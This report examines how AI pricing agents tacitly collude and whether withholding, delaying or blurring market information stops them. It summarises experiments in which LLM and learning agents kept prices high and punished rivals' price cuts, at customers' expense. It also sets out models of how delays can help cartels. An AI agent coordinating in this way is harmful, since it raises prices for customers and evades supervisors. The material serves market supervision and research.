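# Withholding or blurring information to stop AI agents from coordinating harmfully, and what it costs

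## What coordination needs from information, and how it can be withheld

Two shops sell similar goods, and each has an AI agent set its prices to earn as much as possible. The agents exchange no messages, and neither owner has asked for anything improper. In laboratory versions of this market, prices still often settle well above the competitive level, and customers pay the difference. Economists call this tacit collusion because nobody has agreed to anything. It is one form of harmful coordination, meaning behaviour by several agents that raises their joint payoff at the expense of people outside the group. Agents that bid in auctions, trade securities or divide up work can harm an auctioneer, other investors or an employer in the same way.

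Such coordination depends largely on information. An agent that keeps its price high relies on the other doing the same, and it normally has to see whether that is happening. A market designer or supervisor can therefore try to withhold some of this information. An information restriction is any deliberate reduction in what agents learn about each other. Reports may come late, contain random errors, use broad categories, leave out names or give only averages. The restriction applies to the agents, so a platform that hides sellers' prices from other sellers can still keep a full record, which it will need to find out whether the restriction works.

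### Why a high price can hold

Suppose two sellers each earn 100 per period if both keep prices high and 60 if both compete. A seller that alone undercuts earns 150 in that period, because it takes customers from the other. If the sellers set prices only once, each to maximise its own profit, both would compete. Undercutting a high-priced rival earns 150 instead of 100, and keeping a high price against a low-priced rival loses customers. The competitive price, at which each earns 60, is the one-shot Nash equilibrium, where neither seller can gain by changing only its own price.

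Repetition changes this. Let both sellers follow a trigger strategy: cooperate until a sign of cheating appears, then punish by reverting to competition, here for good. Whether the arrangement holds depends on the discount factor, written δ, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a seller values the next period's payoff relative to this one's. Keeping the price high forever is worth 100 + 100δ + 100δ² and so on, which adds up to 100/(1 − δ). Undercutting brings 150 once and 60 in every later period. So the high price holds when

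100/(1 − δ) ≥ 150 + 60δ/(1 − δ),

and multiplying through by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (150 − 100)/(150 − 60) = 50/90 ≈ 0.56.

Cheating brings an extra 50 today and costs 40 in each later period. At a discount factor of 0.5, those future losses are worth 40 today, so cheating pays, but at 0.95 they are worth 760 and it does not. The break-even point is about 0.56. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) prove the general form of this threshold for two sellers in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, and show that it rises with the price the sellers aim for. An owner has little reason to discount profit that arrives an hour later, though, so agents that reprice hourly should easily exceed 0.56.

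The calculation assumes that each seller sees every price cut. Monitoring is what an agent can observe of the others' past actions, and it is imperfect when the observation is noisy, late or incomplete. Keppo and colleagues model imperfect monitoring by assuming that a cut is detected with probability ρ. The cheater still gains 50 at once but suffers the later losses only if caught, so the threshold becomes 50/(50 + 40ρ). The threshold is 0.56 when detection is certain, as before, but rises to 0.71 when ρ is 0.5 and 0.93 when ρ is 0.1.

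Turned round, the same formula is less encouraging for a supervisor. Sellers with a discount factor of 0.95 can sustain the high price as long as they catch about 7 percent of price cuts, because the punishment never ends. If they compete for only five periods and then make peace, they have to catch about 29 percent. A restriction that halved the chance of detection from certainty would leave both arrangements standing. (The model has no false alarms, in which a seller punishes a cut that never happened. Those would hurt the cartel too.)

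### What each restriction attacks

The example allows only two prices, which leaves out one difficulty. In a real market, many prices above the competitive one would raise profits, and sellers who cannot talk have to choose the same one. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) gives this as the reason people generally think tacit collusion is hard to achieve. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, likewise says that sellers need a common focal price, meaning one that stands out to everybody, and the ability to predict how rivals will respond to a deviation.

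Coordination of this kind uses a shared idea of what to do, a way to notice cheating, and a credible punishment, meaning one the punisher would really carry out. Reverting to competition is credible because competing is the best reply to a rival that competes.

| Restriction | What the agents receive | What it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Others' actions, some periods late | Noticing cheating in time; punishment also starts later, so the cheater keeps its gain for longer |
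| Noise | Others' actions with random error added | Noticing cheating, since a low figure may be a cut or an error |
| Coarsening | A broad category in place of an exact value, or a short list of possible actions | Noticing small cuts; a shared idea, where agents signal through fine details of a price or bid |
| Anonymity | Actions without names, or under changing names | Punishment aimed at a particular cheater; a shared idea that rests on stable partnerships |
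| Aggregation minimum | Only a figure pooled over at least a set number of contributors, often with a cap on each one's share | Noticing who cheated and, in a large group, whether anyone did; aimed punishment |

Most of these measures limit what agents can notice. A shared idea is harder to remove because agents may already have it. Lee points out that an agent can find a common price more easily when its rival uses the same decision rule. Coarsening can even help agents arrive at a shared idea they lacked, because if a platform permits five prices instead of five hundred, they have fewer high prices to choose among.

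The number of sellers also matters. With two sellers, anonymity hides nothing, and each can work out the other's price from the average and its own price. With ten sellers that charge about the same, one seller's 10 percent cut lowers the average by about 1 percent, and the others can't tell who made it. A trigger strategy doesn't require identifying that seller, because all the sellers go back to competing, including those that didn't cut their prices. Anonymity therefore mainly hinders punishments aimed at a particular seller.

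None of the five hides everything from an agent, either. If a seller's sales fall while its own price stays the same, it learns something about its rivals, whatever the platform withholds.

### The evidence that AI agents do this

Researchers usually report the degree of collusion as a profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (perfect cartel's profit − competitive profit).

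A profit gain of 0 is the competitive outcome, and 1 is a perfect cartel. Sellers in the running example who average a profit of 90 have a profit gain of (90 − 60)/(100 − 60), or 0.75. The measure comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), the first paper to document clearly that pricing programs can learn collusive strategies by themselves.

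Their sellers were Q-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error an estimated long-run value for each action in each situation and store these values in a table. After each period, an agent takes the cell for the situation it was in and the price it chose, and moves the value there part of the way towards the profit just earned plus δ times the best value available in the next situation. It usually picks the price with the highest value, but sometimes picks at random to explore, and does so less often over time. In the basic experiment there were 15 possible prices and the situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, which makes 225 situations and 3,375 cells to fill. At a typical setting, the agents needed about 850,000 periods to settle down.

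Once their strategies settled, the agents had profit gains between 0.70 and 0.90. High prices alone could mean that the agents had failed to learn how to compete, so Calvano and colleagues forced one agent's price down for a single period. The other agent cut its price in response, which made the deviation unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. Both prices then climbed back, mostly within five to seven periods. Permanent punishment, as in the textbook trigger strategy, never appeared. Because the agents often explored at random, it would have kept them in a price war most of the time.

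In a further check, agents had no memory of past prices, the most complete information restriction possible. They could not punish anything and earned little more than competitive profits. Another check made agents less patient. Lowering the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, below the market's trigger-strategy threshold of about 0.40, cut the profit gain from over 0.80 to 0.16. Except in the no-memory check, agents had perfect monitoring of last period's prices. Calvano and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that Amazon's interface lets sellers look up any product's current and past prices, though a marketplace could decide to change that.

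Such programs took so long to train that it was doubtful firms would ever use them. LLM agents, which use a large language model to make decisions, removed that doubt. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents into the same kind of market for 300 periods. Each agent saw both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, its own sales and profit, and notes it had written to itself. The instructions, which came in two wordings, asked for long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. Prices rose above the competitive level under both wordings, and profits came close to the monopoly level under one. When the researchers replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent raised its next price by about 5 percent of the monopoly markup.

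The evidence that LLM agents punish price cuts is weaker than it is for Q-learning agents. Under the prompt wording that produced the highest prices, a rival's price cut of 1 was associated with a cut of about 0.10 in the next period. Under the other wording, the associated cut was only 0.02, yet prices were still above the competitive level. Some of what keeps LLM agents' prices high may therefore not depend on monitoring. Patience is also less well defined for LLM agents. Telling them that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit barely changed the average price (1.685 against 1.689), but Keppo and colleagues' agents did price competitively when given a discount factor of exactly zero.

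Newer models can still keep profits above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 in February 2026. Average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly, which is a profit gain of 0.43 on a scale from 0 (competition) to 1 (monopoly). Lee ran markets of four sellers using the cheapest models from four providers, with minimal reasoning. When all four sellers used the same model, the profit gain was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and zero for GPT.

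Collusion does not require a large commercial model either. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports a profit gain of 0.44 for a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters that anyone can download. It is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It reached this result without notes from one period to the next, although the experimenters had started it near the competitive price. This is an argument for supervisors to restrict information, because unlike a safeguard built in by a commercial provider, a rule about what the market reveals applies to every seller, including one that runs its own copy of an open model.

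Profit gain can mislead because it measures what sellers earn, and when prices rise above the monopoly level, sellers earn less while customers pay more. This happened in the GPT markets, where prices drifted above the monopoly price and never settled. In the experiments with the small DeepSeek model, an instruction to avoid collusion lowered the profit gain from 0.44 to 0.19 but raised the average price from 1.67 to 1.90. Someone looking only at profit gain would have considered the instruction a success. An information restriction could seem to succeed for the same reason, so its evaluation has to include prices.

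### The argument from human institutions

Much of the case for restricting what AI agents see comes from experience with people. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, a January 2026 survey, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid sort the measures used against human cartels into sanctions, leniency and whistleblowing, monitoring and auditing, market design, and governance, and propose counterparts for AI agents. Information restrictions come under market design, with two precedents. In an open ascending auction, bidders can signal to each other and punish a deviation on the spot, so antitrust practitioners often recommend sealed bids, which let a cartel member defect without immediate detection. The second precedent is a European Commission case in which container shipping lines were found to be signalling price rises through public announcements. The Commission imposed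 no fine but had them stop publishing non-binding price intentions, which removed a means of arriving at a shared idea of future prices rather than making cheating harder to detect.

For AI agents, the survey recommends partitioned views, in which each agent sees a partly overlapping piece of the market, so that an odd observation may reflect either cheating or just different data. It also recommends feedback that arrives late or only in aggregate. For LLM agents, this can extend to withholding full conversation histories and shared memory. Finally, the survey proposes giving agents pseudonyms that change over time so that stable partnerships cannot form.

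Very little of this rests on experiments. For sanctions, Idowu and colleagues report a simulation in which a penalty in the learning rule drove collusion among Q-learning agents towards zero. They report no experimental results for the three information proposals. For delayed and aggregated feedback, they cite only a 2025 paper by Zhang about random noise, which is a different restriction. In a side experiment with the small DeepSeek model, noise made collusion worse if anything. Idowu and colleagues describe their analysis as mainly conceptual and call for comparative tests of which mechanism works under which conditions.

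They also list reasons the analogy might fail. Agents cut off from direct communication may coordinate through the timing or order of their actions, and a restriction that hampers collusion can also hamper legitimate cooperation. Rotating identities also doesn't hide a model's habits. In Lee's markets, Gemini opened at the highest price of the four, while Claude opened lower and cut its price after its rivals did.

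The closest thing to a test of partitioned views is an experiment by Keppo and colleagues, whom the survey cites on other matters, such as the number and diversity of agents. When two patient agents running on a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model could each see the other's past prices, they settled 22 percent above the competitive price. When one of them could see only its own data, they settled 7 percent above it. Using the market's demand formula and assuming both sellers charge the average price, this means profit gain fell from about 0.9 to about 0.36. The effect is large, but it comes from ten runs per condition, and the experiment blinded one agent while the other still saw everything, rather than giving each agent a different part of the information.

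## Finding out which information the coordination runs on

When Keppo and colleagues hid the rival's prices from one of their two agents, prices still stayed 7 percent above the competitive level. The agent that could still see its rival's prices may have kept them there, or part of the margin may not have depended on either agent seeing the other's prices. In the second case, hiding prices from both agents would have changed little. A supervisor needs to know which explanation is right before choosing a restriction, because hiding prices won't stop agents that reach high prices without seeing their rivals' prices.

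### Removing a source, then forcing a price cut

The supervisor can usually tell these cases apart with a two-part test, run in a copy of the market with simulated customers. In the first part, the supervisor removes one source of information per run, such as rivals' past prices, their names or shared notes, and changes nothing else. A removal can be partial, such as showing two past periods instead of a hundred. The agents need time to adapt before the supervisor records any prices. Otherwise, prices may fall only because an agent trained on its rivals' prices is confused without them. Some sources have to be removed together, since an agent that can't see its rivals' prices may be able to work them out from its own sales.

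In the second part, the supervisor forces one agent to cut its price for a single period and compares the others' next prices with those in an identical run without the cut. Calvano and colleagues used this check on their Q-learning agents. If the others cut their prices too, and the agent forced to cut first ends up with less profit overall, the agents have something that works like a punishment. Repeating the forced cut with rivals' prices hidden helps to locate the signal they respond to. Agents that still respond are getting it from somewhere else, probably their own sales.

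A response doesn't prove that the agents have learned to punish, though. An agent that is still learning may lower its price simply because its high price has just earned badly. The supervisor should therefore repeat the cut with learning paused, so that the agents act on what they have already learned but stop updating it. An agent that has learned to punish will still answer the cut, and one whose pricing rule ignores the past can't. (LLM agents carry much of what they have learned in the text they receive. The nearest equivalent for them is to change only the rival's last price in that text.)

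### Spontaneous coupling

Pausing the learning matters for the agents in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022). Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have 2 dollars and decide whether to put the money into a common pool, which is multiplied by a factor g and split equally between them. With g at 1.8, each gets 3.60 if both contribute and 2.00 if neither does. If only one contributes, that agent gets 1.80 and the other gets 3.80. Keeping the money pays more whatever the other agent does, so it corresponds to a low price and contributing to a high one.

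Both are Q-learning agents without any memory of past play, so each stores just two values, one for the high price and one for the low price, and after each period updates only the value of the price it has just charged. In the simulations, they chose at random 10 percent of the time. Play then goes round in a cycle:

1. Both charge the high price. Now and then one of them tries the low price at random and earns 3.80, so the low price's value creeps up until it is the higher of the two.
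2. Alice switches to the low price. Bob's high price now earns only 1.80, and Bob soon switches as well.
3. Both earn 2.00. The low price's value drops quickly, because they update it in nearly every period.
4. They seldom try the high price, so its value stays close to what it was when both were charging it. Before long it looks better again, and both return to it.

The two agents abandon the high price and return to it at about the same time, so neither finds out how badly it does against a low-priced rival. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. They argue that the outcomes are indistinguishable from those of a cartel that punishes under imperfect monitoring, and to an outsider the pattern looks like a price war followed by a truce. But these agents keep no record of what anyone did, so they can't be punishing each other.

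For agents that start with the same values, a continuous-time approximation gives the condition under which coupling can last. The share of random choices, ε, has to stay below

1 − √((2 − g)/g).

At g = 1.8 the threshold is two thirds, and at g = 1.2 it is about 18 percent. Studies of Q-learning in games usually set ε at 10 percent or less, which in both cases is well within the range where harmful coordination can arise. Starting values matter too, since some lead to competition even below the threshold.

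Hiding rivals' actions can't help here, because the agents never saw them, but giving the agents more information does. If each also learned what its other price would have earned in the same period, it would update both values at once, and the high price's value would fall as soon as the rival priced low. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that if a game has a dominant action, one that is best whatever the others do, agents that learn about all their actions at the same speed will find it. They extend the result to a market with 100 possible prices and a unit cost of 2, where such agents end up charging either 2.03 or 2.13.

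Coupling can also divide a market. In another simulation, two advertisers chose which of three keywords to bid on, and bidding on all three was the dominant strategy. In 18 of 50 runs, neither bid on the other's brand name, which raised their expected payoff from 0.3 to 0.6 per round. As a remedy, Banchio and Mantegazza propose telling each bidder afterwards what it would have won and paid with other bids. In its display advertising auctions, Google already reports the minimum bid that would have won. This reveals much less than a full list of bids, which might help bidders collude in the ordinary way.

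These results seem to contradict Calvano and colleagues, whose agents priced almost competitively when they had no memory. Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, traces the difference to exploration. Banchio and Mantegazza's agents never stop exploring, whereas Calvano and colleagues' agents gradually do. Agents that stop exploring can keep prices high only by taking their rivals' prices into account. So a removal test on agents that explore less and less may miss coupling that would appear in agents that keep exploring.

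### Price experiments that move together

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, study sellers that each behave as if they had no competitors. Their sellers use a bandit algorithm, which treats every possible price as a slot machine with an unknown average payout and has to divide its time between trying out machines and playing the best one. The version they analyse, called upper confidence bound or UCB, charges the price with the highest score:

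average profit at that price + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the current period and n is the number of times the seller has charged that price. The second term is a bonus for prices it has seldom tried. Apart from breaking ties, the rule leaves nothing to chance, so two sellers with the same results test the same prices at the same time.

This misleads both sellers. In the simulated market, a seller's sales were 0.48 − 0.9 × its own price + 0.6 × the rival's price. If a seller raises its price by 0.10 and the rival does nothing, sales fall by 0.09. If the rival also raises its price by 0.10 in the same period, sales fall by only 0.03, and the seller concludes that its own price has little effect on sales. In an online appendix, Hansen and colleagues analyze simplified sellers that each fit a straight line to their past sales. These sellers end up charging the competitive price of 0.40 if their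 past prices were uncorrelated, and the monopoly price of 0.80 if they were perfectly correlated.

Which of these happens depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, meaning how much a price experiment reveals compared with the random variation in profits. Hansen and colleagues ran pairs of sellers that used a refined version of UCB for 2 million periods, and recorded the median price over the last 1,000. The median was 0.47 at a ratio of 1/10, 0.48 at 1/2.5, 0.64 at 1 and 0.75 at 10. The two sellers' prices were within a cent of each other in 3 percent of runs at the lowest ratio and 69 percent at the highest.

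There is a proof of the result for the case with no noise and only two prices. Each seller tries each price once in the first two periods. Even if the sellers try them in opposite orders, each undercuts once and is undercut once, so both finish with the same figures. From the third period on, they always charge the same price as each other, and the share of periods in which they charge the low price shrinks towards zero.

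There is some indication of this outside simulations. Hansen and colleagues looked at 830 products on Amazon and used variation in new reviews per day as a rough measure of how much demand fluctuated. For the quarter of products with the steadiest demand, the top two sellers' prices were more closely correlated and higher relative to other sellers' prices. That fits the mechanism, but the data don't show which algorithms the sellers used or what their costs were.

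A rule hiding rivals' prices would not change this market. If anything, the sellers have too little information, since a seller that took its rival's price into account could separate the effects of the two prices. But publishing prices would help only if the algorithms used them, because sellers that can see their rivals' prices but ignore them produce the same result.

### Which learners fall into step

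*The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) examines how far this depends on the algorithm by comparing several families of bandit algorithms in a two-price market where the agents don't know that a rival exists. It explains the results by "synchronicity", which is the share of an agent's periods at a given price in which the other agent charged the same price.

Take the running example, in which each seller earns 100 at the high price, 60 at the low price and 150 by undercutting, and suppose that being undercut brings nothing. If both pick prices by tossing separate coins, synchronicity is one half. The high price then earns 50 on average and the low price 105, so the agents learn to compete. If they always move together, they see 100 for the high price and 60 for the low one. At a synchronicity of s for both prices, the high price looks better when

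100s > 60s + 150(1 − s),

which means when s is above about 0.79. Douglas and colleagues show that agents whose choices are uncorrelated never find the high price better, whatever the payoffs.

Two copies of the same deterministic bandit, an algorithm that makes no random choices, always end up preferring the high price. Agents never end up preferring it if they permanently keep a minimum amount of randomness and their choice probabilities settle down. The outcome varies for agents that explore at random at first and later stick with the price that looks best. If they explore for a fixed time and then commit to one price, longer exploration makes collusion exponentially less likely. But if they reduce exploration gradually, exploring more can bring them closer to collusion, because an early period when both charge the low price makes that price look bad.

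Making the agents different does not reliably prevent collusion. Douglas and colleagues gave two UCB agents different exploration settings, and 41.3 percent of 73,000 simulated markets still ended in collusion. When one agent started up to 99 periods before the other, 37.7 percent did. Small changes in the payoffs or settings could change whether the agents colluded, with no clear pattern, so a supervisor could hardly predict the result without running them.

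The finding about permanent randomness also seems to conflict with spontaneous coupling, since Banchio and Mantegazza's agents explored forever too. The results probably differ because the agents store experience differently. Douglas and colleagues' agents take the plain average of all past results at each price, so a new trial of a price they have seldom charged can change its average a lot. Banchio and Mantegazza's agents give each new result the same fixed weight, so the value of a seldom-tried price stays outdated for a long time.

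### Random choices and noisy reports

Randomness in what agents do and noise in what they see can both break up synchronised learning, but they are not interchangeable. When an agent picks a price at random, independently of its rival, it tests that price against whatever the rival is charging, which gives it the comparison it was missing. Hansen and colleagues replaced UCB with a rule that picked a random price 1 percent of the time and otherwise picked the price with the best record. Median prices were then 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level, compared with a competitive price of 0.40.

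Noise in reports works indirectly. It gives the agent no such comparison, but it leads the two agents to different conclusions, so they try different prices. In Hansen and colleagues' market, this took a lot of noise. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, the random error in profit ran as high as 1 in either direction, about five times the 0.19 a seller earns per period at the monopoly price, and prices still settled well above the competitive level. They fell to 0.48 only when the error reached 2.5. A platform could rarely impose this much noise, because sellers normally know their own profits. Blurring the rival's price instead would have no effect on agents that don't use it.

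The noise also has to differ between agents. If the same error hits two identical deterministic agents that are already synchronized, they stay synchronized. Compte finds something similar for Q-learning agents without memory. Random shocks to payoffs make it harder for them to return to cooperation after a bad spell, and even harder when each agent gets its own shock. But owners may adapt by tilting their agents towards the high price. When Compte let each owner choose how far to tilt, the tilt that was best for each owner restored a similarly high level of cooperation, with or without private shocks.

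Requiring agents to act randomly is difficult because an agent that never stops experimenting keeps losing profit. A seller therefore has little reason to choose one, and a platform that controls only the data feed can't enforce the requirement. The agents' random choices also have to be independent. Douglas and colleagues construct a pair of agents that choose the high price with a probability of 99 percent in even periods and 51 percent in odd ones. Both always act randomly, but they follow the same clock, so their choices stay correlated enough that the high price can look better. None of these experiments used LLM agents, though copies of one model, set to give the same answer to the same input, seem vulnerable to the same problem.

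### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that agents can fail to compete even when they learn better than the agents described so far, which misjudge what a price cut would earn. In its main model, the cheaper of two sellers gets all the customers, total demand is fixed at 1, and the highest possible price is 1. The competitive price is close to zero. The first seller uses a no-regret algorithm, which guarantees that in the long run it earns about as much as it would have with the best single fixed price. The second seller looks for a profitable way to price against that algorithm, and may simply draw its prices from a fixed probability distribution, ignoring everything the first seller does.

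An example shows why such a lottery keeps prices up. Suppose the second seller charges 1 with probability 0.37 and otherwise draws a price between 0.37 and 1, so that the chance of its price being above any x in that range is 0.37/x. A rival that charges x then earns x × 0.37/x, or 0.37 on average, whatever x it chooses. A slight adjustment to the lottery makes a price just under 1 the rival's best reply, and a no-regret learner will find it. The second seller then makes the sale whenever it draws a lower price. This also earns it 0.37 on average, so customers pay about 0.74.

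Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that if one seller uses any no-regret algorithm and the other does at least as well as it would by pricing at random, both get a fixed share of monopoly revenue. The proven share is small, but in their numerical results customers pay on average at least about 0.74 of the monopoly price. For a stricter class of no-regret algorithms, they show that the two sellers' strategies can form a Nash equilibrium, so neither would gain by switching to another algorithm. Customers can therefore pay far more than the competitive price even when neither seller makes threats or fails to optimise. Economists have usually reserved the word collusion for schemes of reward and punishment because they assumed this could not happen.

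Hiding prices would probably only slow this down. The second seller doesn't react to the first one's prices. The learner in the model does use its rival's prices to calculate what other prices would have earned, but the result depends only on the no-regret guarantee, which some algorithms achieve using only their own profits. The pairing of algorithms matters more than whether they see prices. Two learners of a common no-regret type, which favour whatever price would have done best on average so far, price competitively against each other. A supervisor who suspects this mechanism would have to examine the sellers' pricing rules, because no information restriction targets it.

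### When seeing rivals makes sellers compete harder

In some markets, hiding rivals' actions could even raise prices. In *Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1998) put 96 people into groups of four that competed for 40 periods. Some groups saw only their rivals' total quantity or average price. The others also saw what each rival had done and earned.

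In half of the groups, participants chose how much to sell. The market price was 100 minus the total quantity, and each unit cost 1 to produce. A cartel would have sold 49.5 units in total, the one-shot Nash equilibrium was 79.2, and at 99 the price would have fallen to cost. Over the last 20 periods, groups that saw only the total sold 82.56 units on average, at a price of roughly 17, and groups that saw individual figures sold 91.60, at roughly 8. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.008), although each condition had only six groups. When participants set prices instead, the average price was 45.23 with the less detailed information and 41.33 with individual figures, against an equilibrium of 39.25. Prices were again lower with individual figures, but this difference was not significant.

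Imitation may explain this. In the quantity market everybody sells at the same price, so as long as that price is above cost, whoever sells the most earns the most. A participant who copies the most profitable rival therefore sells more. This lowers the price for everyone, but the biggest seller still earns the most and attracts more imitators, until the price approaches cost. Participants can only copy the most profitable rival if they see individual quantities and profits.

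An earlier experiment with the same quantity market resembles the removal test. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997), in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, gave each of 120 participants one of five combinations of information. Groups competed more when they knew more about rivals' quantities and profits, and less when they knew more about demand and costs. A supervisor who removed both kinds of information at once might have seen no change and concluded that neither mattered.

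The groups with less information sold slightly more than the equilibrium quantity, so they weren't running a cartel, and these results don't show that transparency breaks one. The effect may also wear off. *From Imitation to Collusion*, by Friedman, Huck and colleagues, reports a later experiment that ran for 1,200 periods. Prices approached cost within the first 50, but imitation eventually gave way to collusion, as the title indicates. This is a concern for agents that play thousands of rounds a day. Huck and colleagues themselves also cite a case in Denmark, where the competition authority published the prices individual firms charged for concrete in order to encourage competition, and prices rose by 15 to 20 percent.

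One market can contain several of these mechanisms. Simulated AI traders collude through punishment in some conditions and through shared learning errors in others. The table gives a starting point for each pattern.

| Symptom | Likely mechanism | Restriction worth trying |
|---|---|---|
| Agents answer a forced cut even with learning paused, and prices fall when rivals' past prices disappear | Punishment that relies on monitoring | Delay, noise, coarsening or an aggregation minimum; anonymity if the punishment targets one agent |
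| Agents answer a forced cut with learning paused, even when they can't see rivals' prices | Monitoring through their own sales | Delay or noise in sales reports, if the platform controls them; hiding prices alone will fail |
| Prices fall when rivals' past prices disappear, but agents don't answer a forced cut | A shared idea of the right price, taken from the price history | Coarsening or delay of the history |
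| Prices stay high without rivals' data, with short joint price wars; no answer to a cut once learning stops | Spontaneous coupling | None; show each agent what its other prices would have earned |
| Similar agents change prices in the same periods, most of all where demand is steady | Correlated price experiments | Separate noise in each agent's own results, if feasible; otherwise independent random experiments |
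| One seller's prices ignore its rival, the other seller learns, and both earn well | High prices without threats | None; examine the pricing rules |
| Agents copy the most profitable rival, and prices rise when individual results disappear | Competition through imitation | None; keep individual actions and profits visible, and watch for a later drift upwards |

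## How long to delay information

Delay is the simplest restriction to apply when agents keep prices high by watching each other and punishing price cuts. The platform collects the same data but releases them later, so they lose no accuracy. The right length is hard to choose because sellers that care about the future can wait a long time for proof of cheating. When the evidence is noisy, a late report may even help them collude.

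### The delay that patient sellers tolerate

In the running example, the other seller noticed a cut after one period. Suppose it notices only after k periods. The cheater then earns 150 instead of 100 in each of those periods, and 60 in every period after that, so the high price holds when

100/(1 − δ) ≥ 150(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) + 60δᵏ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by (1 − δ) gives 100 ≥ 150 − 90δᵏ, or

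δᵏ ≥ 50/90 ≈ 0.56.

When k equals 1, this reduces to the earlier threshold. If a period is one day, the longest delays at which the high price holds are as follows.

| Daily discount factor | Value today of a dollar received in a year | Longest delay the arrangement survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Almost nothing | 11 days |
| 0.99 | 2.6 cents | 58 days |
| 0.999 | 69 cents | 587 days |
| 0.99974 (10 percent a year) | 91 cents | About 6 years |

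A daily discount factor of 0.99 means valuing next year's profit at less than 3 cents on the dollar, which hardly any firm does. A firm that discounts at an ordinary 10 percent a year could rely on reports six years old. In practice, the factor also has to allow for the chance that the arrangement will end for some other reason. If there is a 1 percent chance each day that a new seller will arrive and spoil the arrangement, the factor can't exceed 0.99, however patient the owner is. Even at 0.99, the platform would have to withhold prices for about two months.

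A firm that switches from daily to hourly repricing is no less patient about next month, so it tolerates about the same delay in days. But if the program applies a fixed discount factor to each period, repricing more often shortens the delay it tolerates. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning agents had a discount factor of 0.95 per period. In the running example, agents with that factor would tolerate a delay of 11 periods, which is less than half a day if they reprice hourly.

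The formula also assumes that punishment lasts forever. A temporary price war deters cheating only if it lasts at least 1.25 times as long as the delay, because each day of undetected cheating gains 50 and each day of a price war loses 40. At a daily discount factor of 0.99, a seven-day price war deters cheating only if the delay is five days or less. Calvano and colleagues' agents mostly returned to high prices within five to seven periods, so a fairly short delay might have been enough to disrupt their collusion, unless they had learned to sustain longer price wars.

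All of this supposes that a seller can't detect cuts from its own sales.

### When late reports help a cartel

The formula treats the evidence as late but perfectly reliable. Noisy evidence also causes false alarms, and a delay can make these rarer.

Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, compare three changes to a partnership: a lower interest rate, less time between decisions, and a shorter lag before the partners receive accumulated information. The three are equivalent with perfect monitoring. When monitoring is imperfect, a lower interest rate still helps cooperation, but the other two changes hurt it if the partners are patient.

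The two sellers can illustrate their argument. Suppose neither can see the other's price or infer it from sales, but the platform publishes a rough daily indicator of competition, which is either good or bad. The indicator is bad on a quarter of days when both sellers keep the high price, and on three quarters of days when one of them cheats.

With daily publication and no discounting, a seller that cheats for a day gains 50 and raises the chance of a bad indicator by one half. If every bad indicator starts a price war, the war has to cost each seller at least 100 to deter cheating. But the indicator is bad on a quarter of days even when nobody cheats, so false alarms cost each seller an average of 25 a day. Average profit is therefore 75 instead of 100, which is a profit gain of 0.38. (A price war costs each seller 15 a day compared with this average, so it has to last about a week.) Even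 patient sellers bear the loss from false alarms, because the alarms continue.

Now let the platform hold the indicators back and publish three at a time. The sellers start a price war only if all three are bad:

- If both are honest, this happens with probability ¼ × ¼ × ¼, or 1 in 64.
- If one cheats on a single day, it happens with probability ¾ × ¼ × ¼, or 3 in 64.
- Cheating for a day therefore adds 2 in 64 to the risk, and the price war has to cost 50 × 32 = 1,600 to deter it.
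- False alarms cost honest sellers 1,600/64 = 25, as before, but they now pay it once every three days.

The average profit rises to about 92, and the profit gain rises from 0.38 to 0.79. Price wars last about 50 days but rarely happen. Cheating on all three days doesn't pay either, since it brings in 150 but adds 26/64 to the probability of losing 1,600.

The sellers couldn't use the same rule with daily reports. If the first day's indicator were good, both would know that no price war could follow, and they would be free to cheat for the next two days. When the platform withholds the indicators until the end of the batch, the sellers stay uncertain and don't cheat. Daily reports that arrive several days late could have a similar effect, because the sellers would again make several decisions before seeing evidence about any of them.

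A batch of n days cuts the cost of false alarms to 25/n a day, but batch length is limited because each added day quadruples the necessary punishment. At a discount factor of 0.999, competing forever would cost a seller at most about 40,000. That is enough for a five-day batch, which needs a punishment of 25,600, but not for a six-day batch, which needs 102,400.

A supervisor could easily choose a delay that helps sellers collude. A three-day delay on noisy data is far too short to stop patient sellers from punishing each other, but it gives them better evidence for deciding when to punish. None of the experiments with Q-learning or LLM agents described so far varied the reporting delay, so it is unknown whether such agents would find these strategies. A test in a simulated market should compare several delays, including none, because collusion may first rise and then fall as the delay grows.

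### Reacting too quickly to noise

Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, take the argument about haste to its limit. Two firms make an identical product and decide how much to supply. Neither sees the other's output, but both see the market price, which depends on the total supply and on random shocks. Sannikov and Skrzypacz prove that as the time between decisions shrinks towards zero, the most the firms can earn falls to the profit they would earn by competing.

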